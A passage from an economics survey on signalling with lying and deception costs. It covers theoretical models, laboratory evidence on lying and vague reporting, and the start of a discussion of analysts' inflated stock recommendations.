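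Managers in Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof's experiment were reluctant to give up control. When their only alternative was to hand over the decision completely, they kept control in 85% of cases if the chance of conflict was 40%, and in 94% if it was 60%. When they could also rule out some of the worker's options, they kept control less often, in 65% and 71%. Under standard theory without lying costs, managers should also avoid full delegation at these levels of conflict, so their choices are consistent with Kartik's result but do not test it.

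## What the penalty is attached to

The lying cost k(m − t)² assumes that the sender must report a number, that somebody compares it with the truth by a standard the receiver also knows, and that the penalty grows without limit as the lie grows. It also assumes a single sender whose bias the receiver knows. Real penalties often differ. A court may ask whether a statement misled anyone, an auditor may compare a figure with an accounting rule instead of the facts, and most fines have a maximum. Relaxing some of these assumptions barely affects the prediction that low types separate and high types pool, while relaxing others overturns it.

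### Silence and vague statements

Sceptical receivers can make silence and vague statements useless, but this also depends on how the penalty treats a vague statement that is false. Kartik suggests basing the penalty on the distance between the truth and the nearest point in the stated range. A sender of type 0.6 who says "between 0.7 and 1" then faces the same penalty as one who claims 0.7.

With b = 1/4 and k = 1, as in the earlier examples, a sceptical receiver responds to "between 0.7 and 1" as she would to a claim of 0.7, with an action of 0.465. For a sender of type 0.6, the vague statement is therefore equivalent to claiming 0.7. For a sender of type 0.8, the statement is true and incurs no penalty, but the sender's loss would be 0.342, compared with 0.088 from claiming 1. Kartik's proof covers only large biases, but the argument also works here. Telling the exact truth also incurs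 no penalty, and it gets an action at least as high as any true but vague statement would, without exceeding the sender's ideal.

When the bias is large, the model moves gradually from cheap talk to verifiable disclosure as k rises, but only once the lying cost is substantial. At b = 1, every type claims to be the best until k exceeds 0.75, so reports carry no information. The cutoff then rises from 0.09 at k = 1 to 0.62 at k = 4 and 0.98 at k = 100, where disclosure is nearly full.

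With a smaller bias, the lowest types may benefit from silence. At b = 1/4 and k = 1, another equilibrium exists in which types below about 0.09 say nothing, the receiver responds to silence with 0.045, and all other types make their usual claims. Silence reduces type 0's loss from 0.063 to 0.042, because this type wants to look slightly better than it is. The equilibrium requires the receiver to respond to a claim of 0.09 with only 0.015, less than her response to silence. The refinement that Kartik uses rules this out, because the type most willing to make that claim is type 0.09 itself. Silence is therefore useless only if receivers trust it less than a modest claim, which experiments would have to test.

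A precise true statement may also cost more than silence, for example because a company has to pay for an audit to make one. Kartik notes that this gives the standard model of costly disclosure when lying costs are prohibitive. Suppose types are uniform between 0 and 1, the sender gains one unit for each unit increase in the receiver's estimate, and a precise statement costs f. If types below s stay silent, the receiver estimates them at s/2. The type at the boundary is indifferent when s − f = s/2, so s = 2f. With f = 0.1, the lowest fifth of types pool in silence and all higher types reveal themselves, which is the reverse of the usual pattern.

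### Penalties for falsehood and penalties for deception

A report can be false without misleading anyone, so a penalty for lying is not the same as a penalty for deception. Bertomeu and Cheynel include both. In their model, the sender wants the receiver's estimate, P(m), to be as high as possible. It observes a signal s of the type t, and also x, the error in the official language. The literally correct report is s + x. An accounting rule, for example, may require a firm to value a building at less than the firm knows it is worth. The sender's payoff is

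P(m) − (c/2)(m − s − x)² − (e/2)(P(m) − E[t|s])².

The first penalty, with weight c (here a lying cost, not a cutoff), applies when the report departs from the literally correct one. The second, with weight e, applies when the receiver's estimate differs from the sender's own estimate, E[t|s]. The type, the signal's error and the language error are all normally distributed, and claims are unbounded.

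Bertomeu and Cheynel look for an equilibrium in which the claim is a linear function of s and x, and the receiver's estimate is a linear function of the claim. Let β be the amount by which her estimate rises per unit of claim. It is the positive solution of

eβ² − (eλ − cΔ)β − c = 0.

λ measures how well the sender knows the type, with λ = 1 when the sender knows it exactly. Δ is the variance of a literally correct report divided by the variance of the type. If the language error averages zero, average inflation is β/c.

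In the table, the sender knows the type (λ = 1), and the type and the language error each have variance 1, so Δ = 2. The weight on the language error is relative to the weight on the type.

| Lying cost c | Deception cost e | Average inflation | Weight on the language error | Receiver's uncertainty left | Sender's expected penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 50% | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.13 | 1 | 50% | 0.03 |
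| 1 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 5% | 0.71 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 28% | 0.81 |

Without a deception penalty, the sender passes on the whole language error, whatever the lying cost. A higher lying cost reduces exaggeration but gives the receiver no more information. With e = 4, the sender has a reason to correct the official measure, but the lying penalty applies to this correction just as it does to exaggeration. Raising c from 1 to 4 cuts average inflation from 0.81 to 0.15 but makes the receiver's uncertainty more than five times as large.

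The deception penalty makes reports more informative but also more inflated. When claims carry more information, the receiver responds more strongly to them, so the sender gains more by exaggerating. The receiver subtracts the average exaggeration, so it does not mislead her. An authority that judged reports only by how far they exceed the truth would conclude that the deception penalty had made reporting worse.

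If the sender knows the type, completing the square turns its payoff in this model into the quadratic loss of the earlier models, with b = 1/e and k = c/e. The last row of the table is therefore the example with b = 1/4 and k = 1, plus a language error. A sender that wants to look as good as possible but dislikes deceiving the receiver behaves like one that wants to look only slightly better than it is. A higher e lowers b and k in the same proportion, so b/k stays at 1/c.

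The equivalence also shows that when claims cannot exceed 1, adding a deception penalty to a lying penalty preserves the pattern and raises the cutoff only slowly. For example, if the language has no error, types are uniform between 0 and 1, and c = 4, the cutoff in the equilibrium with one pool is 0.62 at e = 1, 0.66 at e = 4 and 0.75 at e = 16.

### Choosing between the two penalties

Bertomeu and Cheynel also ask how to get nearly complete information at the lowest cost to the sender. A tiny lying cost achieves this, but the sender's penalties then grow without limit. A better choice is a very high deception cost and a moderate lying cost equal to λ divided by the standard deviation of the language error. In the example, this lying cost is c = 1, and the sender's expected penalties approach 1. They conclude that the law should tolerate some lying but punish deception severely.

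That advice depends on the quality of the language. With no lying penalty and a very high deception cost, senders could use cheap talk with very narrow intervals. In the example their expected penalties would approach 0.89, so they would do better without a lying penalty. Bertomeu and Cheynel show that the lying penalty is worth having only if the type varies enough relative to the language error. When the sender knows the type, the type's standard deviation must be at least 1.13 times that of the error.

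The designer can also punish statements that are both false and misleading by more than the sum of the separate penalties. If this extra penalty were the only one, the sender would pass on exactly half of the language error, and the receiver in the example would have 15% of her uncertainty left. Combined with the other penalties, it can bring the sender's expected cost as close to zero as the designer likes while the receiver learns almost everything.

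This last result is hard to turn into a real rule. The extra term multiplies the size of the lie by the size of the receiver's mistake, so it becomes a discount when the sender overstates the truth but the receiver still underestimates it. At the limit, the discount can cancel the other two penalties. Bertomeu and Cheynel say they do not mean it as a literal payment scheme. A court would also have to establish what the sender knew and what the receiver believed, while a lying penalty requires only the report and the standard.

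Existing law mixes the approaches. The US Securities and Exchange Commission can penalize a company for a material misstatement without showing that investors relied on it, but damages at trial usually depend on whether the misstatement caused a loss.

### Deception as a breach of convention

Bertomeu and Cheynel compare the receiver's belief with what the sender knows. Eilat and Neeman (2023), in *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, compare the receiver's belief with the one she would have held if the sender had followed the usual convention. In the school where every teacher adds 0.2, a teacher who does the same has no deception cost, but a teacher who adds 0.3 or adds nothing has one.

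In their version of the uniform game, the cost is δ times the distance between the average type the receiver infers and the average she should have inferred. If every type reveals itself, pretending to be a type x higher costs the sender δx and reduces the sender's loss from the action by 2bx − x². If δ is at least 2b, no lie is worthwhile and full revelation is an equilibrium. With b = 0.1, δ = 0.2 is enough.

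If δ is lower, the sender's best equilibrium looks like cheap talk with a smaller bias, b − δ/2. At b = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the effective bias is 0.05, so the sender can distinguish three intervals instead of two, and the receiver's average loss falls from 0.031 to 0.016. Eilat and Neeman prove that the sender does best with intervals, although other equilibria can group types that are not next to each other.

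In this model, no equilibrium combines separation among low types with pooling among high types. With a lying cost, a higher type loses less by making the same false claim, but here the penalty for passing as a type 0.1 higher is the same for every type. A penalty that deters one type from doing so therefore deters every type, and a ceiling on claims makes no difference. The model also does not predict exaggeration, because its messages have no literal meaning.

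Full revelation also depends on the shape of the lying cost. In Eilat and Neeman's model, the cost rises at a constant rate from the first small deception. If it were quadratic, a small enough deception would carry almost no cost and full revelation would fail, as it does in Bertomeu and Cheynel's model without a lying cost.

A stronger penalty of this kind can leave the receiver worse informed. In Eilat and Neeman's introductory example, a project is good with probability 1/3, and the receiver approves it if she thinks it is at least as likely to be good as bad. The sender gains 1 from approval. If the penalty for deception is δ times the change in the receiver's belief, δ = 1 is just enough to make honest recommendations an equilibrium, and the receiver makes no mistakes.

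With an unlimited penalty, the sender can do better by recommending every good project and half of the bad ones. A recommended project is then equally likely to be good or bad, so the receiver approves it. She is wrong a third of the time, as often as if she had rejected every project without listening. The penalty does not prevent this, because the sender is following the convention. Setting δ = 2 is enough to keep the sender to it, since recommending a bad project that the convention says to reject would raise her belief by 1/2 and incur a penalty of 1, which cancels the gain. If senders can choose the convention, doubling δ from 1 to 2 therefore removes all the benefit the receiver gets from the advice.

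### Standards the receiver cannot see

In Bertomeu's work, where analysts report against private valuation models, the pool at the top can remain because analysts whose models give very high numbers all report the maximum. If the models vary widely enough, a second pool forms at the lowest claim.

If claims have no limits, very weak enforcement can make reports almost fully informative. Suppose b = 1/4 and types and errors in the private standard both have a variance of 1. Cutting k from 1 to 0.01 then reduces the receiver's remaining uncertainty from 28% to 0.01%. The sender exaggerates by about 25 on average and stretches the whole scale of claims, which makes the error in its private standard too small to matter. Its expected lying cost is 47 times as high as at k = 1.

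The sender's cost stays finite if types are limited to the range from 0 to 1 but claims are not. For uniform types and a quadratic cost, Bertomeu's formula implies that the average lying cost approaches b as k approaches zero. With b = 1/4, the sender's total loss approaches b² + b, or 0.31, compared with 0.15 if the receiver ignored every report. His proof for limited types also assumes, without deriving this from the rest of the model, that the receiver's response approaches the fully informed one in a regular way. It is safer to treat the result as a warning than as an argument for tiny fines. The warning is that almost no penalty can lead to very different reports from no penalty at all.

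The sender may, unexpectedly, want stricter enforcement than the receiver. The receiver wants a lower k because it makes reports more informative. At k = 1 in the same example, a sender with a bias below about 0.45 agrees with her, because it also wants her action to fit the type. A sender with a larger bias prefers stricter enforcement, which would save it from more costly exaggeration.

Many analysts publish a recommendation such as "buy" or "hold" alongside the price target. Bertomeu treats the recommendation as cheap talk and the target as a costly claim. The same target is then better news next to "buy" than next to "hold". When the bias is small, both sides do better with the combination than with a target alone, but best with a recommendation alone. Cheap talk already divides the types finely in that case, and adding a target makes the higher recommendation more tempting, so each recommendation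 has to cover a wider range of types. At a moderate bias, the combination can be the best of the three for both sides.

### Penalties with a maximum

With the quadratic cost, a large enough lie is never worth telling. A maximum penalty removes that protection. Suppose that the scale has no top and that no lie can cost the sender more than F. In the separating equilibrium, a sender far up the scale loses b² from the action and b²/k from exaggerating. It could instead tell a lie big enough to get its ideal action and lose only F. Separation therefore requires

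F ≥ b²(1 + 1/k).

With b = 1/4 and k = 1, the maximum penalty must be at least 0.125. If it is 0.10, every type above about 0.18 would rather tell a big lie and pay the maximum. Types below that still prefer their usual claims, because they exaggerate less and so face a smaller penalty. As k becomes very large, the condition becomes F ≥ b², the same as for a fixed fine.

If the sender wants to look as good as possible, the lowest types are the first to lie. Suppose types run from 0 to 1, claims have no limit and each unit of the receiver's estimate is worth 1 to the sender. Type 0 gets nothing by revealing itself, but gets 1 − F by passing for the best type. Higher types get more by revealing themselves, so they gain less from the same lie. This fits Caskey's result about low types. Bertomeu adds that in Caskey's 2026 model senders can use only two messages when the types have full support.

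What the sender wants therefore determines whether a cap on the fine breaks separation at the top or at the bottom. An analyst who wants clients to buy slightly too much stock would respond differently to the same cap than a job applicant who wants the best possible reference.

### Lies that receivers catch only sometimes

The quadratic cost already covers a fixed chance of being caught and fined. When there is no fine, the effect of discovery depends on what the receiver learns and when. If she sometimes learns the true type before she acts, the sender's claim matters only when she does not learn it, so the sender makes the same choices as in cheap talk.

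The outcome can be very different if she learns only that the claim is false. Suppose b = 0.1, she detects each lie with probability 5%, and she never wrongly accuses an honest sender. Full honesty can then be an equilibrium even though no lie has a direct cost. For example, she can respond to a detected lie with an action of 0 if the claim was at least 0.5, and 1 if it was lower. The lie with the lowest expected loss is then a sender of type 0.375 claiming 0.5, which loses 0.0119, compared with 0.01 for honesty.

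These responses deter lies because the receiver draws extreme conclusions from the lies she detects. She must believe that a sender caught falsely claiming 0.5 is the worst type, and that one caught falsely claiming 0.4 is the best. If she thought a detected liar had exaggerated by 0.1, every sender with room on the scale would gain by exaggerating by 0.1. The sender would get its ideal action if she missed the lie, and would do no worse than by telling the truth if she caught it.

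The receiver's most natural response may be to assume that every detected liar is the worst type. This deters high types from lying, but not low ones. A sender of type 0 that claims 0.1 gets its ideal action if the lie succeeds and an action of 0 if it fails, which is what it would have got by being honest. With a detection rate of 5%, no type gains from a false claim above 0.46, but many low types gain from lower ones. Detection without a fine can therefore lead low types to lie while high types stay honest. The receiver would then have to adjust to the lies, however, and this example does not solve for the resulting equilibrium.

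### Senders with unknown motives

Fischer and Verrecchia's 2000 model, which Bertomeu describes, makes the sender's motive uncertain by giving the manager of a company a private taste z for a higher share price. If the manager's payoff is z times the receiver's action minus (k/2)(m − t)², and her action rises by β per unit of claim, the manager reports

m = t + zβ/k.

If types and tastes are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, the receiver's best response β satisfies β + β³/k² = 1. β is also the share of her uncertainty about the type that the report removes. β is 0.68 at k = 1 and 0.95 at k = 4. At k = 0.01 it is only 0.05, although a receiver who knew the manager's taste could work out the type exactly.

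So the result that any positive lying cost permits full revelation fails when senders' motives are uncertain. Stronger enforcement makes reports more informative in this case, but it can make them less informative when the problem is a poor official language. A regulator who wants better information therefore needs to know whether reports vary mainly because senders have different motives or because the official standard measures the wrong thing.

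Senders may also differ in how easily they can manipulate a report. In Frankel and Kartik's 2019 model, which Bertomeu also cites, only the sender knows its own ability to do so. In a simple version that uses the same equation, each sender's exaggeration is its ability times the stakes times β, where the stakes are the value to the sender of one more unit of the receiver's action. If ability is roughly normally distributed with a variance of 1, the report removes 68% of the receiver's uncertainty when the stakes are 1 and 50% when they are 2. Giving a test more influence over people's careers can therefore make its results less informative, even if each person's ability to manipulate them stays the same.

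### Competing senders

Lying might seem pointless when a second sender has the opposite interest. Suppose a judge must choose between two decisions and would choose the first if t is above 0. One party always wants the first decision and the other always the second. Each reports a number m and has a lying cost of k(m − t)².

Honesty by both parties is not an equilibrium. Suppose the judge receives reports of 0.01 and −0.01. If she sides with the second party, that party could have won by lying when the truth was 0.01, with almost no penalty. If she sides with the first, that party could have done the same when the truth was −0.01. Either way, one party gains from a small lie when the truth is near the point where the decision changes.

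Larger lies are less of a problem. If winning is worth G to each party, neither will tell a lie that costs more than G. When the truth is further than √(G/k) from the boundary at 0, the party in the wrong will not claim that the truth is on its side. With G = 0.04 and k = 1, only cases within 0.2 of the boundary are open to such lies. The difficulty is in close cases near the middle of the scale, not at the top.

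Vaccari analyses competing senders who face a larger penalty the more they misreport. He finds that fully revealing equilibria exist but are implausible, as are all equilibria in which the senders do not randomize. He then identifies conditions under which the remaining equilibria are robust and essentially unique, and applies them to different judicial procedures. Competition therefore replaces one predictable exaggeration with reports that the judge cannot decode by subtracting a known amount.

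### When low types still separate and high types still pool

The pattern still holds when silence and vagueness carry no penalty, if receivers are sceptical enough, and when a deception penalty accompanies a lying cost. It also does not require exaggeration. In *Pre-auction strategic communication*, bidders with values below a threshold report them truthfully, while those above it pool by understating their values and claiming to be exactly at the threshold. A bidder below the threshold gains nothing from claiming more, so even a very small lying cost keeps that bidder honest.

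The separation of low types is more fragile than the pooling of high types. The receiver can infer a type exactly only if they know the sender's motive, the standard for an honest report and the size of the penalty, and only if the penalty keeps rising with the lie. Private standards make every claim a less precise signal of type, but many senders can still claim the maximum. Unknown motives also make claims less precise, and a cap on the penalty can break separation at either end. Pooling at the top mainly requires that senders want to look better and that the scale has a maximum. It disappears when the penalty depends only on departures from a convention, as in Eilat and Neeman's model, or when a rival moves the dispute to the middle of the scale.

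## What laboratory experiments show about lying and belief

In a laboratory, an experimenter can set the sender's bias, see what the sender knows and compare every claim with the truth. Economists have used this control to test whether senders dislike lying even when nobody punishes it, and whether some receivers believe what they read.

### Senders reveal more than cheap talk allows

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, ran a version of the Crawford–Sobel game with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The sender saw a secret number, equally likely to be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and sent the receiver a message naming one of these numbers. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most if the action matched the secret number, while the sender earned most if it matched that number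 plus a bias that both knew. Nobody met the same partner twice, so senders could not build a reputation.

Messages had no direct cost. In the most informative equilibrium, a sender with a bias of 0.5 is fully honest. At a bias of 1.2 or 2, the receiver learns only which of two groups the number belongs to, and at 4 she learns nothing. The table compares these predictions with the correlations Cai and Wang observed.

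| Bias | Secret number and message, predicted | Observed | Secret number and action, predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.21 |

Messages became less informative as the bias rose, as Crawford and Sobel predicted. But at every bias above 0.5, the messages revealed more than the theory allows, which economists call overcommunication. Receivers did not make full use of the extra information. At biases of 1.2 and 2, their actions followed the truth no more closely than they would in the most informative equilibrium.

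At a bias of 4, senders claimed "9" in 332 of 580 messages. How often they did so depended on what they had seen.

| Secret number | Share who claimed 9 | Share who told the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 17% |
| 3 | 48% | 17% |
| 5 | 61% | 19% |
| 7 | 73% | 12% |
| 9 | 83% | 83% |

These results partly resemble the equilibrium with lying costs, in which types above a cutoff make the top claim. But in the experiment, the share of senders making the top claim rises gradually with their type, with no cutoff. This could be because senders have different lying costs, and so different cutoffs, or because they differ in how many steps ahead they think.

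The lower claims fit the theory less well. Of the 80 messages that claimed "5", 35 came from senders who had seen 1 and had apparently just added the bias. The secret number averaged 3.3 when senders claimed "5" and 3.8 when they claimed "3", so the higher claim went with a lower number on average. Kartik's refinement rules out this reversal, but Chen's model with honest senders allows it.

Overcommunication does not seem to come from receivers deferring to a better-informed sender. The results hardly changed when Cai and Wang gave senders a signal that was sometimes wrong. *Pinocchio's Pupil* (Wang, Spezio and Camerer, 2009) also found correlations of about 0.3 at a bias where the theory predicts none. *Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) found similar behaviour among Taiwanese subjects.

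### How many receivers are credulous?

In Cai and Wang's experiment, the average action at a bias of 4 was 5.6, while the average secret number was 4.9. Senders therefore misled receivers on average, which cannot happen in an equilibrium where every receiver is strategic. Receivers earned 66 points a round, less than the 72 they would expect in the babbling equilibrium, where they always choose 5.

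But few receivers were completely credulous. In a session where 32 subjects played 31 rounds at this bias, only three consistently acted as if the messages were true. Another three consistently corrected for the bias as if senders had simply added it. Eleven ignored the messages, nine responded roughly as well as the senders' actual behaviour allowed, and six fitted no pattern.

Three of the 32 receivers were credulous, a share α of about 9%. At this bias, if fewer than half of all receivers are credulous, there is an equilibrium in which every sender claims 9. Credulity alone therefore does not explain why 43% of messages claimed less than 9. The 9% is also rough, because Cai and Wang counted a receiver as credulous if at least 60% of her actions came within one point of the message, which leaves out receivers who only partly believed the messages.

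Against the senders in this session, a receiver who always believed the message could expect 58 points a round, while the best strategy would have earned her 77. Honesty reduced a sender's earnings even more, from 50 points to 23. Even so, Cai and Wang found no clear sign of learning.

People may learn more from richer feedback. Cai and Wang cite an experiment by Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle in which receivers became less gullible. It ran for 60 rounds and showed subjects how other pairs had played. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two senders with private motives addressed the same receiver, and they exaggerated more as the experiment went on. A measured α therefore describes people at a particular level of experience and may not hold for them later.

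### Most liars tell the biggest lie they can

Gneezy (2005) separated a dislike of lying from concern for the other person by comparing people who had to lie to get a selfish outcome with people who could simply choose it. His two main findings, as summarized in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022), were that people were less willing to take the selfish outcome if they had to lie for it, and that they considered how much the lie would hurt the other person.

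Hurkens and Kartik replied that Gneezy's data also fit a simpler account, in which some people never lie and everyone else lies whenever they prefer the outcome that lying brings. In this account, greater harm to the other person makes fewer people want the selfish outcome but does not make the lie itself worse. If the account is right, a lying cost that grows gradually with the lie would describe hardly anyone.

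Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2013) removed the receiver. Their subjects rolled a die in private and reported the result, which determined their pay. The experimenters could not identify individual liars, but they could tell from an excess of high-paying reports that some people had lied. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined data from 90 studies of this kind, covering more than 44,000 people in 47 countries, and found that people give up about three-quarters of what they could gain by lying. If a die pays one unit per point, the average report would be about 4.1, compared with 3.5 if everyone were honest and 6 if everyone reported whatever paid most.

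These averages show that lying has a cost for many people, but not how that cost changes with the size of the lie. Suppose the cost is quadratic and people are paid one unit per point they report, so that a lie of x points gains x and costs kx². Because reports must be whole numbers, a person with k above 1 tells the truth. Someone with k between 1/3 and 1 exaggerates by one point, and only people with k below 1/9 turn a 1 into a 6. If k varied smoothly across people, small lies would be common. If the cost were the same for a lie of any size, each person would either tell the truth or claim the maximum.

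The data fit a fixed cost of lying much better than a quadratic one. Lafky and colleagues asked subjects to report the lower of two dice, and the computer recorded the true rolls. Of all reports, 28% were true, 58% were lies that gave the maximum and only 14% were smaller lies. The share of true reports also rose with the true number, apart from a dip at 2, and reached 44% at 5. A fixed cost predicts this rise, because a person who rolls 5 can gain only one point by lying. With the quadratic cost, anyone with k below 1 would lie after every roll below 6, so the share would stay flat.

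In *Lying Aversion and Vague Communication*, Sun and Papadokonstantaki (2023) asked students to report a random number from 1 to 10 and paid them half a dollar per point. In one set of sessions, the experimenters could see the number but could not link it to a person. Of 97 students, 42 lied, and 41 of those claimed 10.

Smaller lies seem to come from a wish to look honest. In another part of the experiment, where the experimenters could not see the numbers, students who reported under their own names averaged 7.0, while anonymous students averaged 8.2. The named students were also more likely to claim 8 or 9 instead of 10. Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018) also attribute partial lies to a dislike of lying combined with a concern for looking honest. Abeler and colleagues identify being honest and being seen as honest as the two main motives for telling the truth.

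A fixed cost of lying changes what a receiver can learn. Suppose types run from 1 to 10, half of all senders always tell the truth and the rest always claim 10. A claim of 9 then reveals type 9, while the average type behind a claim of 10 is only 5.9. In Kartik's equilibrium, receivers can infer a low type from its predictable exaggeration, but here they can identify a low type only if the sender is honest. Strategic receivers would trust 9 more than 10, so some liars would start claiming 9.

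A concern for looking honest has a similar effect, because it draws people to claims just below the maximum. These claims would probably fill the gap that Kartik predicts there. Unlike his lying cost, this concern also depends on what the audience infers from a claim.

The experiments support a pool at the top more than the graded exaggeration below it. However, they measure conscience, and the theory also includes formal penalties, such as fines, which a regulator can make grow with the size of a lie even if guilt does not. The die tasks also pay people more for every extra point, so they do not show how far people would exaggerate if they wanted to look only slightly better than they are.

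The strength of people's aversion to lying also varies a great deal. Lafky and colleagues' subjects took about 70% of the possible gain from lying, while the average in the 90 studies was about 25%. Lafky's subjects had just played two strategic games in which lying could be profitable, which may have made lying seem more acceptable.

### Conscience, effort or calculation?

Senders may tell the truth out of conscience or because they expect to benefit from it. Lafky and colleagues tried to separate these motives by recording how senders reasoned. The sender saw a colour, blue or green, and could say "blue", "green" or "either". The table shows the points each side earned from each of the receiver's three possible actions.

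| Action | Sender, if blue | Receiver, if blue | Sender, if green | Receiver, if green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| Y | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Z | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In equilibrium, the messages convey no information, so the receiver chooses the safe option, Z, and earns 50. Receivers in the experiment earned 57.6 on average, so senders again revealed more than the theory predicts.

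The 160 subjects in the main treatment played in teams of two. Before choosing a message, each member told the other what they expected the receiver to do, which message they recommended and why. The computer then picked one member's final choice, so both had a reason to argue their case well. 85% of messages were the most profitable choice given what the senders said they expected the receiver to do. Payoffs came up in 95% of the written explanations, and honesty for its own sake in only 6%.

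The colour green is the better test, because telling the truth can then reduce the sender's earnings. Only 6% of messages in that case were true statements that sacrificed expected earnings, while 24% were lies that did so. If conscience were the main reason senders gave up earnings, such true statements should be more common than such lies.

Conscience may still play a part. In the experiment's second game, senders announced which of two moves they would make, and when their choices did not maximize expected earnings, 77% of their announcements were true. In a separate treatment of the colour game without teams, senders said "green" in 17% of messages, compared with 4% with teams, so discussing money with a teammate may have discouraged costly honesty. People may also hesitate to mention conscience when trying to persuade a teammate to earn more.

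Lafky and colleagues also compared each sender's behaviour in the colour game with the same person's die report. Senders who reported their die rolls honestly sent true messages 89% of the time, compared with 75% for the others, but a person's honesty in one task was mostly a poor predictor of their honesty in the other. A lying cost estimated from die rolls is therefore not a reliable value of k for a game with a receiver.

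Wang and colleagues looked for physical signs of the lying cost. Senders saw a number from 1 to 5 and had a bias of 0, 1 or 2, while a camera tracked their eyes. Just after senders chose a message, their pupils were about 2% larger for each point of exaggeration. The bias by itself had no effect on pupil size. Pupils widen with both stress and mental effort, so the result could reflect guilt or the effort of planning a lie.

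The senders' gaze suggests that they lie less partly because lying takes mental effort. They looked about five times longer at the payoffs for the true number than at those for any other number, as if they found it hard to think like someone who did not know it. At the largest bias, senders who looked longer at the receiver's payoffs told bigger lies, averaging 0.88 points compared with 0.71 for the others. If guilt about the receiver's losses were the main restraint, one would expect the opposite.

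The evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from ten senders. It also does not show how the lying cost changes with the size of the lie. The statistical model assumes that pupil size changes by the same amount for each extra point of exaggeration, so it cannot be used to test whether small lies have almost no lying cost.

How much the other player earns can also affect whether people lie. In experiments by Cabrales, Feri and colleagues (2025), some senders who seemed to have a lying cost deceived receivers even when the two players' interests did not conflict, to stop the receivers from earning more than them. An experimenter who looked only at how often these senders lied would underestimate their lying cost, because envy gives them an extra reason to lie.

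### Vague answers instead of lies

Sun and Papadokonstantaki also let students report several numbers at once, and the computer paid them for one of them, chosen at random. A student who had seen 6 could report "6, 9 or 10", which includes the truth but raises the average payment from 6 points to 8.3.

In the sessions where the experimenters could see the number but not the person, the share of students who lied fell from 43% to 31% when vague answers were available. Sixteen students lied when they had to give one number but told the truth when they could be vague. Their average report fell from 9.9 to 8.7, so they gave up about 60 cents to avoid an outright lie. Students who told the truth in both tasks used vagueness to earn more, and their average report rose from 5.6 to 6.9.

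These students were avoiding false statements more than inaccurate ones. But 16 of the 67 who told the truth when vagueness was available gave an exact number below 10, although adding 10 to the report would have paid them more without making it false. These 16 seem to have valued accuracy itself, which a fixed cost for literal falsehood does not capture.

People were also vaguer when others could identify them. Three-quarters of the named students gave vague answers, compared with about half of the anonymous ones. The named students also listed more numbers and avoided obvious combinations such as the true number plus 10. This suggests they expected the experimenters to see through such answers.

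In theory, strategic receivers make vagueness useless by interpreting it sceptically. Sun and Papadokonstantaki could not test this, because their computer paid every report at face value. In Lafky and colleagues' colour game, senders who had seen green sent 92% of the "either" messages. A receiver who understood this would choose Y and expect about 74 points, but 49% of receivers chose the safe action, which paid 50, as if "either" were uninformative. Vagueness therefore worked for many senders, who wanted receivers to choose the safe action.

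*Deceptive Communication* compares direct lies with silence, claimed ignorance and partial truths. It reports that senders prefer evasion to direct lying, especially when they can tell part of the truth, and that receivers respond strongly to the wording. Kartik's model in which silence and vague statements are free rules out this effect of wording, because its receivers respond only to what a statement implies about the sender's type.

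### Putting a price on lying

A direct test of Kartik's model would charge senders a monetary cost of k(m − t)², vary k and check whether the cutoff moved as predicted. None of the experiments above does this. Their estimates of the lying cost come from behaviour, and a dislike of lying can produce the same behaviour as a mistaken belief about the receiver.

De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) compared several models with the same data. Their senders could send free messages, visibly destroy some of their own money to make a message more credible, or do both. Most relied on free messages. These messages tended to become less effective only when interests diverged further, and senders with high types then began to destroy money. A model based on Kartik's lying costs fitted the data best. This is evidence that lying has some cost in a game with a real receiver, although a good fit does not show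 that the cost comes from conscience.

Agranov, Dasgupta and Schotter (2022), in *Trust Me*, studied senders and receivers for whom lying and deception had psychological costs. These costs made people better off overall, but competition from a second sender did not. Competing senders lied a great deal, and receivers failed to see through them.

Experimenters have also fined senders for lying. Senders told the truth more often under the fines when their only other option was an explicit lie. When they could also credibly pretend not to know the answer, they largely switched from lying to pretending, and the fines no longer increased truth-telling. Senders also found pretending less uncomfortable than lying.

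## Inflated reports in finance, schools and hiring

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know the sender's bias, and they often learn the truth late or never. The table applies the theory to four kinds of report.

| Report | Sender's aim | Cost of misreporting | Likely believers | Highest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock rating | More buyers for a client's shares | Damage to the analyst's reputation and pay | Individual investors | "Strong buy" |
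| Company earnings | A higher share price | Fines, or profits lost later | Investors who accept the reported figure | None |
| Course grade | Better prospects for students | Conscience, disapproval from colleagues | Employers who do not know the school's standards | A |
| Job application | Getting hired | Being found out at the interview or in the job | Employers who trust a well-written letter | A perfect match with the job |

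The evidence is best for stock ratings, because later share prices give some idea of how good the advice was and trading records show how investors responded.

### Analysts who rate their own bank's clients

When a company first sells shares to the public, an analyst at the investment bank managing the sale (the lead underwriter) often covers the stock afterwards. Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, studied 391 American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. In the first year, lead underwriters' analysts issued 112 "buy" recommendations on these stocks and other firms' analysts issued 102.

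The underwriters' analysts had good reason to report favorably on clients. Analysts who helped bring in underwriting business could earn bonuses two to four times as large as those of analysts who did not. In an internal memo, Morgan Stanley set out a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients". But analysts also had reason to protect their reputations, which affected their pay and depended partly on an annual poll of more than 750 money managers and institutions.

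The table shows average returns on the recommended stocks, relative to companies of similar size.

| Period | Lead underwriter's "buy" | Other analysts' "buy" |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around the recommendation | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| One year from the recommendation | −5.3% | +13.1% |

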